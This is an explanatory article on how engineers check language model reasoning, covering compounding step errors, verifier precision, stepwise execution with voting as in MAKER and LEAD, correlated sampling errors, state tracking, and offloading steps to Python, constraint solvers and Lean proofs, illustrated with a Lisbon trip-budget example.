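# Checking language model reasoning: verifiers, constraint checks and step-by-step execution

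## Why long reasoning goes wrong and what a check can do about it

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. On a hard question, the model usually writes out its working before it answers. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides this process into three parts: the query, which is everything the model receives; the reasoning trace, which is the text it writes while working towards an answer; and the answer itself. Software that examines a trace first splits it into steps, often at sentence ends or blank lines. Models trained to write long traces, in which they try approaches, backtrack and revise, are called reasoning models.

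A language model generates each token from the text before it, so a mistake becomes part of the text it uses to write the rest. Engineers therefore build checks around the model. The generator is the model that produces the reasoning or the answer. A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects an answer or a step, such as a program, a solver, a trained grader or another model. The scaffold is the software around the model that splits tasks, calls tools, runs checks and controls retries.

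### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task takes *s* steps, each depending on the one before, and the model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it gets every step right is p^s, so for a hundred steps at 99% each, it is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the popularity of this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who in 2023 applied it to single tokens and concluded that such models were doomed on long outputs.

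In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to one half. The limit is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the accuracy per step. This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy per step, including one that comes from a check, allows a much longer task.

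The formula's result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves that without this assumption, the success rate of a hundred steps that are each 99% reliable could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.99, depending on whether the errors fall in different attempts or all in the same ones. There is evidence that actual models do better than the formula predicts in some cases and worse in others.

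The formula is too pessimistic when a model corrects its mistakes or when a wrong step doesn't affect the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped which steps feed into which in 1,260 traces, and used another model to judge individual steps in mathematics and science. In the reasoning models examined, 79.6% of erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was still correct, and 14.4% led to a wrong answer.

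It is less clear how far this self-repair reaches. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the traces of four open models. On grade-school problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the planted error was never corrected in the trace. The smallest of the three seldom recovered from its own errors. On the unaltered problems, it reached a wrong conclusion in its trace and then gave a wrong answer 15.6% of the time, but it gave a right answer after a wrong conclusion only 1.9% of the time. The two studies are compatible if models repair many slips while still working but seldom overturn a conclusion once they have reached it. A planted error may also be easier to spot than one that follows from the model's own misreading of the problem.

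The formula overestimates success when earlier errors make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, answering without a reasoning trace, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of getting every total right fell below one half within 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to include a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less often the model performed the hundredth addition correctly, even when they scored that addition on its own. Larger models were just as susceptible. Qwen3 models that wrote a reasoning trace at each turn were not susceptible, so the effect matters most in scaffolds that run a model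 without one.

Other long tasks show a similar decline. The error rate per entry generally rose with length in *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark of long procedural outputs. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy on repetitive tasks stayed almost perfect up to a certain length, then collapsed faster than it would have with a constant error rate.

A single value of *p* also doesn't show where the errors occur. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places by slides and jumps, with the best strategy written into the prompt. Most moves had error rates near zero, but on the larger boards a few went wrong more than half the time. If one step has a success rate of 0.4, the whole task can have a success rate of at most 0.4. Voting among several attempts at the step did not fix the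 problem, because the model tended to repeat the same mistake. Arbuzov and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from uneven errors. If only ten decisions in a long text have a real chance of going wrong, the exponent should be ten, and 0.99^10 is about 0.90. But their paper assembles other people's findings and does not measure the number of such decisions on any benchmark.

The same dispute has arisen over AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. If so, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord changed position after later analyses suggested that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI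 agents* (2026) argues that curves of success against task length cannot show whether the risk falls during a task, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant risk, produces the same curve as a falling risk. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two. An overall success rate therefore does not show system builders which steps need a check.

### Three responses, on one small example

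A user asks for a three-night trip to Lisbon for two people, costing no more than €900. The generator finds flights for €280 and a hotel at €120 a night, but it multiplies by two nights instead of three and writes down €240. Meals at €180 and museum tickets at €70 bring the total to €770. Since that seems to leave €130, the generator adds a boat tour for €120. It records a total of €890, but the plan actually costs €1,010. Adding the tour was reasonable given the written total, but it put the trip over budget because of the multiplication error several steps earlier.

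One response is to execute the task in small steps. The scaffold splits flights, hotel and meals into separate calls, gives each call only the facts it needs, and can do the multiplication in code. This leaves less old text that can mislead the model. But if one call passes a wrong figure to the next, later calls may never have the information needed to detect the error. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

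Another approach is to test constraints, which are requirements stated precisely enough for a program to check, such as that the prices add up to at most €900, every night has a bed, and no two activities overlap. Adding up the true prices would have immediately exposed the error in the Lisbon plan. But the program tests only the constraints somebody wrote down. If the museum closes on Mondays and no constraint mentions opening hours, a plan with a Monday visit passes. Coverage, the share of possible errors or requirements that the checks examine, is low here.

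The budget program is already a verifier in the broad sense. The remaining response is to add one that can check more than the budget, such as a second language model that reads the request and the plan together and answers "accept" or "reject". It may notice the Monday closure, which no rule covered, but it may also overlook the missing €120. Timing also matters, because an answer check runs once, on the finished plan, whereas a process check after the hotel booking would have kept the boat tour out of the plan.

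All of this assumes that checking is easier than solving, which is true of only some tasks. Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, treat this asymmetry as a main reason why verification designs differ so much from task to task. For example, checking an itinerary's totals is far easier than finding a good itinerary, but judging whether the travellers will like it is not obviously easier than writing it.

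### Generating, ranking and verifying

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) gave an early description of the generate-then-verify scheme for language models in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a generator on grade-school word problems, drew 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model to predict the label. At test time, the system drew 100 new solutions and returned the one the second model scored highest, which improved results about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. They considered the scheme necessary because models of the time had "no mechanism to correct their own errors", which is no longer true of reasoning models.

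Strictly speaking, that system is a ranker, so it always returns something. If all five candidate plans for Lisbon break the budget, it returns the one that looks least bad. A verifier that accepts or rejects plans can reject all five, and the scaffold then either draws new ones (resampling) or returns no answer (abstention). Neither a ranker nor a verifier can supply a good plan that the generator never produced. In *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026), generation determines which solutions are available and verification determines which one the system returns. A generator that is right one time in five has a 0.89 probability of producing at least one right answer in ten independent attempts, but the user receives it only if the system selects it.

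Giving a verifier too many candidate solutions to choose from can also make results worse. With one of their smaller models, Cobbe and colleagues found that results improved up to about 400 candidates and then declined. They suggest that a large enough pool contains wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

### What an acceptance is worth

A verifier can err in two ways. It can pass a wrong answer or step, which is a false acceptance (many papers call this a false positive). It can also reject a correct answer or step, which is a false rejection, as when a rule that expects "2 hours" rejects "120 minutes". False rejections lead to extra attempts or leave the user without an answer, while false acceptances give the user errors that the verifier has approved.

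Three numbers determine how far to trust the stamp: the generator's accuracy *a*, the share *t* of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the share *f* of wrong answers that it accepts. Take 1,000 answers from a generator with *a* = 0.6 and a verifier with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2. Of the 600 correct answers the verifier accepts 540, and of the 400 wrong ones it accepts 80. So 540 of the 620 accepted answers are correct, or 87%. This share is the precision, and in general

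precision = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

If the same verifier checks a weaker generator with *a* = 0.2, it accepts 180 of the 200 correct answers and 160 of the 800 wrong ones. Precision drops to 53% because there are more wrong answers for it to let through, so an accepted answer is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The check still raises the share of correct answers from 20% to 53%, a slightly larger gain in percentage points than the stronger generator's rise from 60% to 87%. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call this increase verifier gain in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*

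Aksu writes the same result in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by *t*/*f*, which is 4.5 here. This raises the stronger generator's odds from 1.5:1 to 6.75:1 and the weaker one's from 0.25:1 to 1.125:1. The weaker generator would need a ratio of 27 to reach 87%, which at the same *t* means cutting false acceptances from 20% to about 3%.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a system that keeps drawing answers until one passes a check. The system's success rate is the chance that any answer passes multiplied by the precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. More attempts push the chance of a pass towards 1 but don't change the precision, so resampling can't make up for a check that accepts wrong answers. With the paper's weaker generator, ten attempts yield an accepted answer 98% of the time and a correct one 52% of the time.

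In practice, a verifier's *t* and *f* depend on the generator, so rates measured on one generator's output are a poor guide to the rates on another's. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 verifier models with 15 generators and found that verifiers accept a larger share of correct answers when the generator is stronger. Errors from weak generators are easier to reject because they more often contain obvious self-contradictions. If the verifier had *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1 on the weaker generator's output, precision would be 67% instead of 53%.

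The same arithmetic applies to single steps, where a check can limit how errors compound. If the verifier from the example checks each of the hundred 99% steps, and the scaffold redoes any step the verifier rejects, an accepted step is correct with probability 0.998. The probability that all hundred are correct rises from 0.37 to 0.80, and the task takes about 112 attempts in total. This estimate assumes that every step is equally hard and every retry is independent. At one of Pushkin and Abbé's hard steps, where the success rate is 0.4, the same check raises the probability of a correct step to only 0.75, so the whole task can't have a higher chance of success than that.

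### Where the verifier's standard comes from

The rates describe how often a verifier errs, but they don't show what it compares an answer with. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) proposes a ladder that sorts verifiers by where their standard comes from. The ladder is one author's proposal and not an established scale, but it is worth asking where any verifier's standard comes from.

| Source of the standard | Yin's level | In the Lisbon example |
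|---|---|---|
| The model's own word | L0 | The generator adds "I have checked the budget" |
| Rules taken from the task text | L1 | A program compares the plan's stated total with €900 |
| An independent fact | L2 | A program looks up each price in the hotel's and airline's booking systems |
| A formal system that can decide the matter | L3 for one property, L4 for a whole domain | A solver searches every combination of listed flights and hotels and proves which ones fit the budget |

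The Lisbon plan passes the first two checks, since its stated total is €890. Yin adds a top level, L5, for a verifier that could decide any property, and argues that no such verifier can exist. A second language model's verdict does not count as an independent fact on this ladder, because its errors may have the same cause as the generator's. The second model stays at L0 unless it can consult a more reliable source.

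An acceptance at L3 means something different from an acceptance at L2. In one of Yin's mathematics problems, the correct answer was the pair of values 0 and 2, but the system proposed only 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that value, but substitution tests only proposed values, so it could not reveal the missing 0. A solver revealed the omission by computing the full set of solutions. However, a solver checks only the problem as encoded. If the encoding leaves out the hotel's city tax, the proof that a plan fits the budget can be valid and the travellers can still overspend.

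In Yin's case studies, the checks did not improve accuracy in mathematics, but the studies used only one family of models. Language models that applied the ladder to about 50 verification schemes agreed well with one another but only moderately with Yin, and no independent human raters have tried it yet. A high level on the ladder also does not imply a low error rate. For example, a booking database is an independent source, but if it is a day out of date, a check against it will pass a price that has since gone up.

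## Splitting a task into steps and running them one at a time

Stepwise execution replaces one long model call with many short ones, like the separate calls for flights, hotel and meals in the Lisbon example. The procedure has the same outline for any task:

1. Choose the step size, which can be anything from a single calculation to a whole stage of the task.
2. Write a prompt with the instructions for the step and the current state, meaning the facts that this step and later ones need. Leave out the rest of the history.
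3. Ask the model for the result of the step and for the new state.
4. Check the reply, or draw several replies and take a vote.
5. Put the accepted state into the next prompt and continue.

Earlier prompting methods also divided problems into steps. In least-to-most prompting (2022), the model solves a series of easier subproblems, and in plan-and-solve prompting (2023), it writes a plan before the solution. Pushkin and Abbé note that these methods typically run within one response, so the model still works from the full reasoning trace at every step.

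### Planning and execution

Splitting a task into steps helps most when a model can find the right method but makes mistakes carrying it out. In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether this explains why reasoning models fail at the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^D − 1 moves. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) reported that leading models reliably solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell sharply to zero with more. Including the solution strategy in the prompt barely helped. The paper presented this collapse as a limit of the models' reasoning. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) replied that the same models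 could write a program that produces the full solution.

Sinha and colleagues attribute the collapse to execution, because the models followed the right procedure for many moves before going wrong. Their running-total task supports this explanation. Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, but they became less accurate when they had to carry a total from turn to turn. Planning and execution are hard to separate, though, because applying a general rule to a particular position takes some reasoning. In Pushkin and Abbé's Hanoi tests, with the strategy in the prompt, o4-mini mostly chose the wrong move and seldom misplaced the disks after choosing the right one.

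Models differ greatly in how much they can execute in one call. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, but the models that answered without a reasoning trace managed six at most. The best step size also differed between models. When the researchers fixed the total number of additions and varied how many went into each turn, Qwen3-32B did worse with many tiny turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with either very small or very large ones.

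Newer models still do worse as chains get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models write code that simulates three-dimensional scenes in which one event leads to the next. GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short chains, and Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around five stages. GPT-6 Astra's score declined least when it worked through Codex CLI, a coding scaffold, so the software around a model also affects how well it handles long chains.

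### How MAKER works

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that splits the Tower of Hanoi into the smallest possible steps, with one move per model call. Each prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model outputs the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt.

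MAKER decides each step by "first-to-ahead-by-*k*" voting, drawing replies until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. With *k* = 3, three identical replies settle the step. If one of the first three differs, the leading answer is ahead by only one vote and needs two more to win.

The scaffold also discards any reply that exceeds a set length or breaks the required format, and samples a new one. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging. They reasoned that overlong or malformed replies often reflect faulty reasoning, so repairing the format would keep answers that are more likely to be wrong.

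Let *p* be the chance that a single reply is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong replies agree with one another. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Every such pair has the same ratio, so this is also the odds that the right answer wins the step. For a task of *s* steps, with errors independent from step to step,

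probability of full success = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^k)^(−s).

With 20 disks, *s* is 1,048,575. If each reply is right 99% of the time, the odds that a single reply is right are 99 to 1. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the odds to 99³, or about 970,000 to 1, so we would still expect about one wrong step in the whole run. Requiring a lead of four makes even one error in the run unlikely.

| Required lead *k* | Expected wrong steps | Probability of full success |
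|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | about 10,500 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

### Why small steps are cheaper

Each vote raises the right answer's lead by one with probability *p* and lowers it by one otherwise, so the lead grows by an average of 2*p* − 1 per vote. Reaching a lead of *k* therefore takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes. In the example with *k* = 4, that is 4.1 votes per step and about 4.3 million calls in total.

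Longer tasks need only a slightly larger lead. At 99% accuracy, increasing the lead by one vote allows about 99 times as many steps for the same chance of success. So the required lead *k* grows with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, and the total number of votes grows as *s* ln *s*. The votes on one step can run at the same time, which means the waiting time grows only in proportion to *s*.

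Things look very different if each call handles several steps. Two replies then count as the same vote only if they agree on every step. At 99% accuracy, a reply covering 100 steps is entirely right only 37% of the time, and most of the wrong replies go wrong in different places, so they match nothing. With *m* steps per call, and *c* as the cost of generating one step, Meyerson and colleagues estimate the total as

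cost ≈ *c s k* / (*p*^(m−1) (2*p* − 1)).

The factor *p*^(m−1) in the denominator makes the cost grow exponentially with *m*. For the same *k*, using calls of 100 steps costs 2.7 times as much as using single-step calls, and using calls of 1,000 steps costs about 23,000 times as much. The comparison somewhat overstates the cost of larger calls, because it prices a call of *m* steps the same as *m* single-step calls, although the larger call needs the instructions only once. That saving matters when *m* is small, but exponential growth soon outweighs it.

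### The million-step run

To choose a model and a value of *k*, Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on a sample of steps. Some small models without reasoning traces did about as well per step as more expensive reasoning models. The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, whose error rate on replies of normal length was on the order of one in a thousand, and set *k* to 3. The scaffold discarded replies longer than 750 tokens. MAKER then solved the 20-disk puzzle without error. The first three votes settled the vast majority of steps, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with each further round.

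Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The only legal move on that turn was to shift disk 2. In the wrong replies reproduced in the paper, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, treated disk 14 as the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. These replies agreed on the move but recorded the new position differently, so they counted as two separate answers. If the vote had covered only the move, they would have counted as votes for the same answer. A program that checks whether any disk lies on a smaller one would have rejected both versions.

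The run also produced evidence on strict parsing. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two replies were both wrong. If errors were independent, there would be no more than one or two such steps in a million. There were many more with a generous length limit and a lenient parser that repaired common format errors, and red-flagging reduced the number. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, but they were so rare that removing them hardly changed the overall error rate. Strictness helped mainly by removing errors that several replies shared. Besides checking the format, the strict parser rejected any position that did not contain each disk from 1 to 20 exactly once.

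Before the full run, the researchers found no shared errors in two sets of replies to the same 10,000 steps. But at one error per thousand steps, each set would contain only about ten errors, so this test could easily have missed a modest overlap.

### When the most common answer is wrong

Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. The right answer then wins the vote 23% of the time with *k* = 3 and less than 2% of the time with *k* = 10. If the wrong replies were all different, the right answer would usually win, so you can't tell from a step's accuracy alone whether voting will help.

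Pushkin and Abbé tested MAKER's method on the Checkers Jumping puzzle, in which a few hard steps cause most of the failures. They compared one call per step, the same calls with first-to-ahead-by-3 voting, and their own method, LEAD. The table gives the share of attempts that solved the whole puzzle.

| Model and pieces per side | One call per step | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
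| o4-mini, 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 with voting failed every time with 15 pieces per side but nearly always succeeded with 16, even though the larger puzzle needs more moves. The failures came from a particular position that the model got wrong more than half the time. Models typically erred by losing or adding a piece when they wrote out a long row of identical pieces. The Tower of Hanoi avoids this problem because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but they did not test the idea. In scaffold design, the format of the state may matter as much as the size of the step.

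LEAD gives the model a little more context on difficult steps. It first samples several replies for the next step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, the model generates eight-move sequences, starting from the current position and from the one before it. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts moves already made and chooses the next move by a vote among the rest. The model often gets a step right in the middle of a longer sequence even if it gets the same step wrong when it comes first.

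This recovery raised token use for o4-mini with 13 pieces per side to about 7 million per attempt, compared with 1.5 million for plain voting. LEAD also does the extra work only when the initial replies disagree. For GPT-5.2 with 17 pieces per side, those replies often agreed on a wrong answer, and the researchers had to draw 70 per step to get disagreement. LEAD was not always better than plain voting. With Qwen3-235B-Thinking and 14 pieces per side, plain voting solved every puzzle and LEAD solved 84%.

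### How often samples share errors

Some designs assume that repeated samples fail independently. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes splitting and voting for business use, justifies this assumption by noting that the calls use different random seeds and sampling temperatures. But a different seed does not change what the model has learned or how it tends to misread a prompt. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026), which presents a mathematical theory of agent networks, leaves out the problem by assuming that an agent returns either a correct result or none.

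According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), *N* samples whose errors have an average correlation ρ are worth only *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.3, eight samples count as 2.6 votes, and no number of samples can count as more than 3.3. Giving each sample a different strategy, such as trying small cases or working backwards, did not help in that study of competition mathematics.

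Voting can do a lot of damage on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested voting among 64 samples on graduate-level science questions. It lowered expected accuracy on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B, both small, older models without reasoning training. Average accuracy still rose by three or four percentage points, because a minority of questions improved a great deal. That may be acceptable on a test of separate questions, but in a chain of dependent steps, improvement on some steps cannot make up for near-certain failure on another.

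Majority voting can also fail to help stronger models. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote among three samples of a Gemini model scored 77.4, slightly below the 78.5 from a single call. When the model got a question wrong, it tended to misinterpret the video in the same way each time.

Reasoning traces seem to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. They matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on one set of mathematics problems, the rate rose from 0.30 to 0.49. But reasoning also made the models right more often, which left fewer problems where the spread of wrong answers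 mattered. On balance, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement on that set with or without reasoning. Weighting the votes by the model's confidence did not beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 tests.

*ExComm* (2026), however, found little overlap between the intermediate errors in four parallel runs of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, using other models as judges. In competition mathematics, 5.6% of errors matched an error in another run. The figure was 13.6% on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. Around 70% of errors contradicted something another run had found, so comparing runs can reveal them. But even a small overlap matters in a very long task. With one error per thousand steps and independent errors, the first two votes would both be wrong about once in a million steps. If 5% of errors recur in the second reply, that rises to about 50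 times in a million steps.

Majority voting also ignores the reasoning behind each vote. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead had a model compare the reasoning traces where they diverge. This beat majority voting by about 3 percentage points on average in tests with small models.

### Passing on the right state

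Making each call short does not correct wrong or missing inputs. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) traces the errors in one 64-step run of a summing task. Nineteen arose because the model lacked a value it needed, 26 followed from earlier wrong totals, and none was a new miscalculation.

Voting on each calculation does not correct numbers that a model copies wrongly between steps. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint, through 196 dependent tool calls. Exact tools did the arithmetic, while the model carried four large numbers from call to call. With one hosting provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were right. Another 71 produced none, although some were development runs that the researchers had aborted. The most common new mistake was putting the four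 numbers in the wrong order after a round, and several runs skipped rounds 40 to 47. When other model calls replaced the exact tools, a vote among three replies removed most arithmetic errors. But if the model making the calls had copied a number wrongly, all three replies were based on the same wrong number.

A scaffold can store such values itself. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger with a running count in each entry. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval raised one count in the history by ten, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When each later message began with the correct count, all 20 runs recovered within two steps. The experiment used only one small model, and the reminders were always correct. Ordinary code can supply correct reminders for a counter, but not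 for a state that only a model can judge.

Adding more context can also cause errors. In the same ledger task, giving the model a list of the codes already seen reduced its errors in spotting repeated codes but caused counting errors in every run. Sinha and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on their running-total task improved as they cut the number of past turns in the prompt. Their task suits such cuts because each total depends only on the previous total and the new number.

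Cutting context can also remove information the model needs. In the MD5 experiment, success collapsed when the scaffold deleted the model's earlier reasoning traces, which served as its working memory. In MAKER, the explicit state contains everything the next step needs, so deleting the rest does no harm.

Shortening prompts does not always reduce computation, either. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), which used GPT-6-class models to control robots, dropping old observations kept performance about the same and shortened execution. Model services can reuse stored computation when a prompt begins with the same text as the previous one. Removing the history broke that match, so the number of tokens processed from scratch rose seven- to eightfold.

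### Beyond the puzzle

The researchers gave MAKER the strategy, every step was a single move, and the number of moves was known in advance. In most practical tasks, a person or model must decide what the steps are. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that understand a goal but divide it into steps that are wrong, incomplete or badly ordered. Voting on individual steps cannot fix such a plan, because every voter may carry out a pointless step correctly. Adding a separate planning stage does not always help. In *Embo-Harness*, it took extra time and did not improve performance.

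Steps in ordinary work also depend on one another in less orderly ways. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) considers value-added tax calculations, where misclassifying a sale can distort later decisions about jurisdiction, rate and exemptions. Splitting the task into more model calls does not necessarily improve the results, because each handoff can introduce new errors.

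Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version of MAKER that finds its own steps, testing it on the multiplication of large numbers. Some calls proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others solved the pieces, and further calls voted on the proposed splits and solutions. As the number of votes increased, the system reached a perfect score on five-digit numbers and about 95% on six-digit numbers, again with gpt-4.1-mini. This task requires more than following a known list of moves, but multiplication still has exact answers and well-known ways to break it down. The result does not show how well the method would work on a legal analysis or a software project, where two good replies may have almost no sentences in common and the scaffold must first determine whether they agree.

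A short program can solve both of the tasks on which MAKER succeeded, using almost no compute. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this for the Tower of Hanoi and defend the puzzle as a test of how far model calls can scale. A builder who needs the answer has no reason to run millions of votes, or to use voting for any single step that code can do.

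## Handing steps to code, solvers and proof checkers

If a step has an exact procedure, the model can translate it into a program, a set of formulas or a mathematical statement, and ordinary software can then compute the result or decide whether a claim follows. Researchers call this translation formalisation. The software won't make a mistake in a long addition or drop a premise halfway through. But a language model still does the translating, and the software can't check the translation against the original wording.

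### Running a program

In program-aided language models (PAL, 2023), the model writes Python code where it would otherwise do arithmetic in its trace, and an interpreter runs the code. In the Lisbon example, the generator multiplied the hotel price by two nights and wrote down €240. With PAL, it might write:

```python
nights = (date(2027, 5, 10) - date(2027, 5, 7)).days
hotel = 120 * nights
```

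The interpreter returns 360. If the model had written `120 * 2`, the interpreter would have returned 240 just as reliably. Having the program calculate the number of nights from the booking dates is safer, because the model then has one fewer number to get right. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that PAL also leaves the logical deductions between calculations unchecked.

### Asking a solver

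A constraint solver takes a set of formulas and searches for values that make all of them true. To test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, the scaffold gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If no values satisfy them all, the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false, so the conclusion follows.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice scored higher than Bob, Charlie scored lower than Alice, and Diana scored higher than Charlie. Asked whether Bob or Diana scored higher, the model reasoned in ordinary language and answered Diana. A solver given the three premises and "Diana did not score higher than Bob" can satisfy all four statements, for instance with Alice on 10, Bob on 8, Diana on 5 and Charlie on 3, so the model's conclusion doesn't follow. The opposite conclusion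 doesn't follow either, because Bob and Diana can swap scores without breaking any premise.

In Logic-LM (2023), an early system of this kind, a language model translates the whole problem into a solver's language at once, and the solver works out the answer. LINC (2023) does the same with first-order logic. One wrong line in the translation can ruin the result, so several newer systems translate one step at a time.

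### Proving a statement in Lean

A solver has to find an answer itself and may run out of time on a hard question, whereas a proof assistant checks a proof that a person or a model supplies. The example below, in the proof assistant Lean, proves that the sum of two odd numbers is even.

```lean
theorem odd_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
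  exact ⟨m + n + 1, by omega⟩
```

The first line is the statement, and the rest is the proof. It writes *a* as 2*m* + 1 and *b* as 2*n* + 1, then gives *m* + *n* + 1 as half of their sum. Commands such as `obtain` and `omega` are tactics, which build the detailed argument. Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the system, then checks every inference in that argument, so a faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted.

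Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models because a model does no harm if it invents nonsense. The proof checker rejects the invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

A Lean file can still contain gaps. Reviewers look for the marker `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, and for axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. *Odd* and *Even* in the example come from Mathlib, a community-maintained Lean library. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) describes a Lean proof as a graph of definitions that refer to one another, some from Mathlib and some written by the proof's own authors. The kernel does not check whether any of these definitions express the intended concepts.

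### Checking one claim at a time

Usmanova and colleagues built SymStep mainly for logic grid puzzles, in which each person has a different pet, drink or job and a list of clues determines who has what. On each turn, the model makes one claim in a fixed format, such as `DEDUCE: Alice, pet, Cat`. The scaffold keeps a table of the values still possible for each person. When it accepts the claim about Alice, it removes the cat from everyone else's options. If that leaves Bob with only the dog, it fills in the dog without another model call. If a claim would leave somebody with no possible pet, the scaffold rejects it and reports the contradiction to the model. A second version also gives a hint after each accepted claim, naming the open cell with the fewest remaining options and listing them.

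The table shows how many puzzles Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, solved with each method.

| Method | Researchers' own puzzles (14) | ZebraLogicBench (35) | Scheduling (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning trace, then answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer, then self-review | 5 | not tested | 2 |
| Logic-LM | 0 | not tested | 0 |
| SymStep | 12 | 28 | 5 |
| SymStep with hints | 14 | 34 | 4 |

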